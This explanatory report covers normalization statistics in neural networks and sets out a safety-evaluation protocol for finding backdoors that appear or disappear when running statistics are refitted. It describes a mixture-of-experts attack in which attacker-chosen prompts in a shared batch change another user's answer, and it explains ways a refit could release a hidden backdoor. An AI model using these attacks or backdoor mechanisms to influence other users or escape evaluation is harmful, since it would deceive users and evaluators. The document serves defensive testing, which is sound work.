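Most current open-weight language models use *RMS normalization*, according to *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama and Mistral among the models that use it. *Bug or Feature²* also notes that vision transformers keep layer normalization, and that the convolutional networks inside diffusion models, which generate images, use group normalization.

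Batch normalization remains common in convolutional vision models. All the networks in Shen and Li's main audit are ResNets that came with running statistics. In *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025), Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues call batch normalization a standard tool for image classification, object detection and segmentation, although the systems they cite date from 2015 to 2017. The object detector that lost most of its precision after a refit is a more recent example, from a 2026 paper.

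Some speech encoders have this weakness too. The original Conformer, a 2020 design that combines convolution with attention, places batch normalization after one of its convolutions. It is less clear how many current speech systems have kept that layer.

A system that accepts images or speech may combine a language model with an encoder of a different design. If the encoder uses batch normalization, someone could change what the language model receives by replacing the encoder's running statistics, even though the language model has no such statistics.

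### Normalization as a channel between positions

Batch statistics can carry specific information as well as a general disturbance. Pfrommer and colleagues found that networks can learn to use normalization statistics to pass on information about position. They used sequences of random numbers, where "distance" means the number of positions between two entries.

A convolutional layer computes each output from a few neighbouring positions. The network had 32 layers with filters five positions wide, so each output could normally depend only on inputs up to 64 positions away. It received a sequence of 600 random numbers and was trained to output each number's place in the sequence, from −0.5 at the start to 0.5 at the end. The random numbers contain no information about position, so the network has to infer it from the ends of the sequence, which it can detect because the layers add zeros there.

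Without normalization, the network succeeded only within 64 positions of an end and gave about 0, the average answer, everywhere else. Pfrommer and colleagues added instance normalization, which computes each channel's mean and variance over all positions in one input. The average prediction then rose along the whole sequence, though individual predictions were noisy.

The layer computes the mean and variance from all positions and applies them to each one, so a change at one position affects every other. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the network can direct a signal to a nearby position because both positions receive some of the same random numbers. To test this, they processed two sequences of 129 numbers separately but with shared normalization statistics, and trained the network to tell which was which. The network failed when the sequences had few numbers in common and succeeded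 once they shared about half.

Batch normalization also worked as a channel in a test with batches of four sequences of 250 numbers each, but it was less effective because all four sequences change the same averages. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the running statistics instead of batch statistics to make predictions.

Networks trained on small batches can get worse in evaluation mode. The usual explanation is that the stored averages don't match the batch averages. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the network may also lose a source of information it had learned to use. They tested this only on the position task, so it is unclear how much this loss contributes to the problem in ordinary classifiers.

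Layer normalization in a transformer doesn't let information pass between tokens through the normalization statistics, because it never pools activations from different tokens. Such a route would also be unnecessary, since attention already combines information from distant tokens. In convolutional networks, layer normalization usually pools over positions, so knowing that a network uses layer normalization isn't enough to tell whether information can pass this way.

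### How other requests can still change an answer

Language-model services also batch different users' requests. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that one input in a batch can affect the calculations for another only if the model has mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

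Mixture-of-experts models are vulnerable when each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens per batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this limit to change a model's answer to "1+1=". They controlled the seven other prompts in a batch of eight and placed the target prompt last. Each expert could take 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. After 60 rounds of random changes, the seven prompts filled an expert that the target needed, and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

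In this attack, one user's text did influence another user's answer, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The model had given "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%, so a small disturbance was enough to change the answer. The attack failed when each expert could take half of the tokens in the batch, or when the prompts were in random order. Hayes and colleagues had to add the limit on tokens per expert themselves, because the model they used, Mixtral-8×7B, has none by default. The effect ends with the batch, because the model stores nothing from it.

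Rounding affects a much wider range of models. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Adding from left to right gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to the much larger number. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

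The order of addition can depend on how many requests the server is processing. To calculate the root mean square for RMS normalization, the graphics processor adds up the squares of a token's activations. When the batch is large, each of its cores can handle whole tokens. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one token's sum among several cores and combine the parts. This can change the last digits of the result. Matrix multiplication and attention have the same problem.

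Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a large Qwen3 model with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They requested 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

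With software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But it was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to serve 1,000 short requests, compared with 26 for the standard version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another version, built by the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models. But *LLM-42* (2026) says the slowdown may be why operators largely reserve such modes for debugging and verification.

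Thinking Machines Lab stresses that no information leaks between requests here. The rounding depends on the size of the batch, whereas batch statistics depend on what the other inputs contain. Someone who sends many requests might change how the server rounds, but couldn't steer another user's answer by choosing the words in them. The effect is also limited to rounding error, while an extreme input can move a batch mean by any amount.

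Rounding changes the next token only when the most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A long answer contains many close choices, and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

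Answers can vary even when a server processes each request alone. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies requests handled one at a time, some of which reuse saved calculations from an earlier request with the same beginning. This reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which can change the answer. Like running statistics, the saved calculations outlast a request, but they replace results that the server would otherwise recompute, so the saved and recomputed results should differ only by rounding.

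### Scales fitted during quantization

Quantization can give a language model stored values computed from data. In *static* integer quantization, the developer runs calibration data through the model beforehand and uses the results to fix a scale for each set of activations. Like running statistics, these scales affect every later prediction.

Suppose the integers run from −127 to 127 and the largest activation in the calibration data is 12.7. Each step is then worth 0.1, so an activation of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If one unusual input in the calibration data produces an activation of 127, each step is worth 1 and 0.34 becomes 0. If the calibration data contain no large activations, the model will cut off any that occur later. The choice of calibration data can therefore change behaviour here too, although the scale can't shift activations in a chosen direction as a stored mean can.

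Shen and Li tested whether this matters for unlearning claims, using 118 unlearned image classifiers. Of these, 71 were ResNets and 47 were Swin transformers, which use layer normalization. They fitted 8-bit scales to each model using the largest activation found in 512 retained pictures, and repeated this 13 times per model with new samples.

| | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 71 | 47 |
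| Activation scales per model | 52 | 149 |
| Models that shifted by more than 1.2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Largest average shift in forget accuracy | 0.29 points | 0.17 points |
| Models that shifted when all calibration pictures came from the forget set | 3 | 0 |
| Largest shift in that case | 6.14 points | 0.27 points |

The result is reassuring for these models, but the test was narrow. It covered one way of choosing the scales, one level of precision and one calibration size, and it could reliably detect only shifts of about 2 points or more. All the models, including the transformers, classified CIFAR-100 pictures, so no language model was tested. Shen and Li also calibrated with ordinary pictures. Because the largest activation sets the scale, a single picture designed to produce an extreme value could do more damage than any of theirs.

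A system can instead compute the scales while it runs. If it uses one scale for the whole batch, an extreme activation in one user's request makes the rounding coarser for every other request in the batch. A request's output would then depend partly on what the other requests contain, as it does with batch statistics. Giving each token its own scale would prevent this. Shen and Li's experiment used stored scales, so it can't show how large the effect would be.

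## How should a safety evaluation control for normalization statistics?

A safety test of a batch-normalized model applies to its trained weights with one set of normalization statistics, and the result may not hold for the same weights with a different set. The evaluator therefore needs to find out which statistics the test used and repeat it with others the model could plausibly end up with.

The table lists the steps in order. Researchers have used or tested most of them, but mainly to measure accuracy. Nobody seems to have published a study of the whole sequence on a backdoored model, so it is an inference that the sequence applies to hidden behaviour.

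| Step | Failure it catches | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights and the running statistics separately | the statistics change while the weights stay the same | published practice |
| Record the mode, batch size, batch composition and the data behind the statistics | nobody can repeat the test or explain a different result | published failures |
| Hash the statistics again after the test | the evaluation itself rewrites the model | published failures, but the check is an inference |
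| Compare predictions on inputs run alone and in varied batches | other inputs change a prediction | published |
| Repeat the whole safety test after several refits on trusted data | the result holds only for the shipped statistics | published for accuracy only |
| Repeat it after the worst refits the deployment would allow | an unusual refit does harm that ordinary ones don't | published for accuracy only |
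| Report results with both shipped and refitted statistics | readers take one choice of statistics for the only one | published recommendation |
| Test again after any update | the old result no longer describes the model | published for accuracy only |
| If behaviour has changed, cross old and new weights with old and new statistics | the evaluator blames the wrong part of the model | partly published |

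### Identifying the model under test

A hash function turns a file's contents into a short code, and changing even one number changes the code. A single hash of a checkpoint can show that something changed, but separate hashes of the weights and the statistics let an evaluator tell which. Shen and Li computed both after every refit, and their program stopped if the weights had changed or if the statistics hadn't. The second condition matters because a refit that silently does nothing would make any model look stable. The affine parameters belong in the same hash as the weights. If the model has stored quantization scales, they need a separate hash.

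Keeping a copy of the shipped statistics also helps, because a refit can't recover them exactly. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* tested AI agents on damaged object detectors, some of which had lost their stored statistics. The agents found the cause in all three runs and re-estimated the values from deployment pictures, but their recovery scores were only 0.59 to 0.72. The original values came from training data, which the deployment pictures only approximated. For a ResNet-18, a backup would take about 38 kilobytes (9,600 numbers at four bytes each).

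The written record should cover anything that could change the statistics or how the model uses them, including the composition of each batch and whether the model was in training or evaluation mode. Hajaj and Gillies cut a classifier's error by more than four-fifths just by balancing the classes in each test batch. Jawandhia and colleagues traced a model's collapse to training mode. They warn that the same thing could happen to any unlearning method that uses single-class batches, and that researchers rarely document it.

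The record should include which pictures the developer used to compute the statistics, how the developer cropped and scaled them, and the rule for averaging. Shen and Li found that one release's configuration file specified different cropping from its training script, and they had to follow the script.

Before changing anything, the evaluator should reproduce the model's published accuracy. In the same release, preparing the test pictures correctly gave 83.28%, exactly the published figure, while two similar preparations gave 82.17% and 81.31%. An evaluator who skipped this check could mistake a preparation error of one or two points for an effect of the statistics.

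### Looking for changes during the test

Hashing the statistics before and after the test shows whether the evaluation changed them. This would have caught the forum user's accident, in which running a single photograph through the model in training mode changed its later outputs.

An unchanged hash doesn't prove that the predictions used the stored values, because a layer that normalizes with batch statistics and stores nothing also leaves the hash unchanged. To cover that case, the evaluator can run each test picture alone and then again in separate batches with ordinary mixed pictures, pictures from a single class, corrupted pictures and extreme pictures.

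In evaluation mode, the results should agree except for rounding, which can occasionally change a label. Shen and Li traced one such change to software that used different calculation routines for different batch sizes. A few label changes in close decisions are therefore normal, but changes that depend on what else is in the batch need an explanation.

When a model's outputs change with batching, the cause may have nothing to do with normalization. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026), the classifier labelled 8 of 100 recordings differently when it processed them in batches of 256 rather than singly. The cause was code that made a recording's scores depend on its position in the batch, so an evaluator should vary the order of a batch as well as its contents.

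The researchers wrote an adapter to make batched runs reproduce the single-input results. It gave the same predictions on 32 inputs, but later checks found rare differences in the scores, and they eventually ran all 725,070 inputs one at a time.

A small check can miss a rare effect. If the batch changes 1% of predictions, a test on 32 independent inputs has a 72% chance of finding no changed predictions. With 300 inputs, the chance falls to about 5%.

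Some systems use batch statistics by design. For these, a picture run alone is a poor reference because statistics computed from a single picture are very inaccurate. The evaluator should instead keep the batch at its normal size and change only the other pictures in it.

### Fixing the statistics before scoring

*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki, 2026) describes a practical way to remove the batch's influence. The researchers train a classifier on one *domain* (a kind of picture, such as foggy scenes or paintings) after another. After each round of training, the model adapts to unlabelled pictures from the next domain. The researchers then test it on that domain and all the earlier ones.

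They score the adapted model in two ways. Their *test-batch protocol* normalizes each picture with the statistics of its test batch. Their main protocol, the *batch-independent protocol*, uses the statistics estimated during adaptation and keeps them fixed during scoring. No prediction then depends on the other test pictures, so how the researchers batch them can't affect the score.

The table gives the average accuracy of ResNets over six benchmarks, using two adaptation methods. One version of the model keeps no old training images and the other keeps 200.

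| Statistics used for scoring | Test batches | No pictures kept | 200 pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the test batch | mixed domains | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| from the test batch | one domain each | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| fixed before scoring | either | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| stored ones, without adaptation | either | 43.4% | 58.3% |

With batch statistics, the same model gains up to 7 points when the test pictures are sorted by domain. The protocol also affects whether adaptation appears to help. For the model that keeps no pictures, adaptation seems to add 10.5 points when the researchers score mixed batches with batch statistics, but it lowers the score by 1.5 points when they fix the statistics first.

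The fixed statistics give lower scores because they describe only the newest domain, while the test covers all of them. After the model adapted to a new domain, its accuracy on the previous one fell by 25 to 28 points with fixed statistics. With batch statistics it fell by only about 4 to 8 points, because those statistics were computed partly from the old pictures.

Following this protocol, an evaluator can fix the statistics before scoring, report where they came from, and use the same source for every model in a comparison. But the score applies only to a system that uses fixed statistics in the same way. If the deployed model will use batch statistics, the evaluator also has to test it with them, including in batches that contain malicious inputs. Robust ways of computing the statistics may reduce the risk from such inputs, but the evaluator still has to measure it.

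### Repeating the safety test after refits

The next step is to refit the statistics on trusted pictures and run the whole safety test again, because a backdoor can appear or disappear without changing accuracy on ordinary pictures. The repeated test should include the search for unknown triggers, since the search with the shipped statistics could miss a trigger that works only after a refit.

One refit may give an unrepresentative answer. Across Shen and Li's ten refits, the number of CIFAR-100 models that switched between pass and fail ranged from 6 to 9. Other details mattered less. Changing the order of the images or the batch size did not affect accuracy with their layer-by-layer method. Using 4,000 or 16,000 images instead of 8,000 typically changed a model's result by 0.10 to 0.15 points.

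Refitting takes little compute. One pass over 15 checkpoints, including scoring, took Shen and Li 3,368 seconds on part of an A100 graphics processor, or about 225 seconds per checkpoint. At that rate, ten refits of one checkpoint take just over 37 minutes, within the "under 40 GPU-minutes" they report. That figure covers only accuracy measurements. A search for unknown triggers could take much longer, and the evaluator would have to repeat it after each refit.

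There doesn't seem to be a shortcut for identifying which models need this. Shen and Li tried to predict the effect of a refit from three quantities: how far the shipped statistics were from the original model's, how many batches each layer had counted, and how far the weights had moved. Weight movement was a significant predictor in four of nine groups of models, and neither of the other two predicted the effect reliably across groups.

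Testing ordinary refits can't show what an unusual one would do. In one of Li Combeau and colleagues' ImageNet-C sequences, adapting to shot noise lowered accuracy on what the model had already learned from 43.5% to 40.4%. Two rounds later, adapting to defocus blur lowered it from 42.5% to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. The adaptation methods also changed some trained parameters, but the researchers attribute most of the damage in their experiments to the normalization statistics.

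The evaluator should therefore list the refits allowed in deployment and look for the most harmful ones. Plausible candidates include refits on pictures from a single class, on pictures with one kind of corruption, with the smallest allowed batch, or with the largest allowed momentum. If outsiders can supply the data, the evaluator should also search for the pictures that most raise the attack success rate. The report should give the worst result as well as the average. If the operator locks the statistics and checks their hash whenever the model loads, no refits are allowed and the evaluator can skip this step.

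A refit can itself damage a model, so a bad result afterwards doesn't prove that the model has a hidden behaviour. Refitting damaged the fault-free object detector, and it also did damage when Shen and Li prepared the pictures in the wrong way. Shen and Li call their own refit "a second defensible convention and not a correction". The evaluator should therefore run the same refits on a comparison model without the suspected backdoor.

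A refit is most accurate when the trusted pictures resemble the training data, but the evaluator may have to get such pictures from the developer whose model is under test. Repeating the refit with pictures from an independent source would at least show whether the result depends on who chose them.

### Separating the effects of weights and statistics

An update usually changes both the weights and the statistics, so comparing the old checkpoint with the new one can't show which one caused a change in behaviour. A *two-by-two design* tests all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new statistics.

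Take a hypothetical road-sign classifier whose developer fine-tunes it on new photographs. An evaluator tests pictures with a small yellow square and finds these attack success rates:

| | Old statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 1% | 4% |
| **New weights** | 6% | 80% |

On their own, the new statistics add 3 points and the new weights add 5. If the two effects simply added up, the fully updated model would have a rate of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9%. It actually has a rate of 80%. The difference is the *interaction*:

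interaction = 80 − 4 − 6 + 1 = 71 points

How much of the increase comes from the statistics therefore depends on whether the evaluator changes them before or after the weights. The statistics account for 3 of the 79 points if they are changed first, and 74 if the weights are changed first.

An interaction can be partly an effect of the scale used to measure it. Small changes that simply add up in the scores can produce a large jump in the success rate, as in Saffarini's layer-by-layer test. One rough check is to multiply odds instead of adding percentages. The new statistics multiply the odds of a successful attack by about 4.1, and the new weights multiply them by about 6.3. Together these would raise the success rate from 1% to 21%, still far below 80%, so the scale doesn't explain the interaction in this case. Comparing the scores themselves would be a better test.

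Other results would point to other causes. All the figures in this table are hypothetical too.

| Both old | New statistics only | New weights only | Both new | Interaction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 80% | 0 | the old weights already supported the behaviour, and the new statistics released it |
| 1% | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0 | the new weights introduced it, whichever statistics the model uses |
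| 1% | 80% | 80% | 80% | −79 | either change is enough |
| 80% | 1% | 80% | 1% | 0 | the new statistics suppress it, and a later refit could bring it back |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 | no sign of this behaviour in any combination |

The first and third rows show why the evaluator should report all four rates and not just the interaction. The interaction can be zero even when the statistics have a strong effect, and a large negative interaction can mean that the behaviour has two separate causes.

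The mixed combinations can also mislead, because they pair weights with statistics that another network produced, and this mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. Of Shen and Li's twins, the network that kept the original statistics after training on wrong labels classified only 13% of test pictures correctly. If the road-sign classifier were that badly damaged, its 6% attack success rate would be weak evidence about a backdoor. The evaluator therefore needs to measure ordinary accuracy in all four combinations.

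To separate the two possible reasons for the 6% attack success rate, the evaluator can keep the new weights and refit the statistics on the old data, so that they fit the network again. If attack success rises to about 80%, the new weights contain the backdoor and the outdated statistics were only interfering with it. If it stays near 6% while ordinary accuracy is good, the backdoor depends on the data used to compute the new statistics. That would be much stronger evidence that the new statistics release the backdoor.

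The twins come close to a complete two-by-two experiment of weights and statistics. Shen and Li report the accuracy of the original network and of both combinations with new weights, but not of the original weights with the new statistics. That last combination would show whether new statistics alone can change what the old weights do. Nobody seems to have published all four results for a backdoor.

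### Reporting the results and testing again

Shen and Li suggest adding one line to each published result, stating that the main figure uses the shipped statistics, which data and image preparation were used for the refit, and how much the refit changed the result. They advise against replacing the shipped statistics or requiring everyone to use the same kind of refit. For a safety decision, it seems sensible to be stricter and pass the model only if it passes with every set of statistics the deployment allows.

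A model should be tested again after fine-tuning, pruning, merging, quantization, or any adaptation that changes its stored statistics or weights. In one version of their system, Li Combeau and colleagues stored separate statistics for each earlier domain while the weights kept changing. With one adaptation method, accuracy on the first two domains fell to 14.9%, compared with 56.9% when each round of training started from the pre-adaptation weights. The system had a built-in check on the stored statistics, but it missed the collapse because it used only images from the latest domain. Each new test should therefore include the old test data.

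A model can pass every step and still have a hidden behaviour. If the behaviour appeared after one random refit in twenty, all ten refits would miss it about 60% of the time. The tests may also use the wrong trigger, and a fault in the weights may leave the statistics looking normal. In two of the object detectors in *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?*, a fault in one layer had lowered average precision by 5 points in one and 9 in the other. The agents found nothing unusual in the statistics and declared both models free of faults.

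Evaluators can at least measure how sensitive their methods are. Shen and Li added a known shift to the results for 150 models, and their test detected a shift of 1.5 points in 134 of them and 2 points in all 150. Evaluators could do something similar for backdoors by building a model whose backdoor works only after a refit and checking whether their protocol finds it.

### What developers currently record

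Shen and Li audited two public releases, and neither records which images, preprocessing or averaging rule produced its running statistics. The number of batches each layer had processed didn't help identify them, because it was nearly the same in every checkpoint. Some of the code no longer ran as published, so Shen and Li had to infer how those methods treated the statistics.

Research papers contain little more on this. The survey searched unlearning papers for terms such as "running mean" and found four that mention the statistics, including one by Jawandhia and colleagues. The other three contain only two or three matching terms each, and none treats the statistics as something that could affect its comparison. Some researchers may still have handled the statistics consistently without writing about it. For example, Jawandhia and colleagues' public code has included a refit test since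 24 June 2026, but the first version of their paper, from 2 June, doesn't mention one.

Shen and Li looked at papers and model releases, not at formal evaluation standards, so their survey can't show whether any standard requires these records. They consider the records easy to keep, but only the developer can supply them, because others can't tell from the statistics which pictures produced them.
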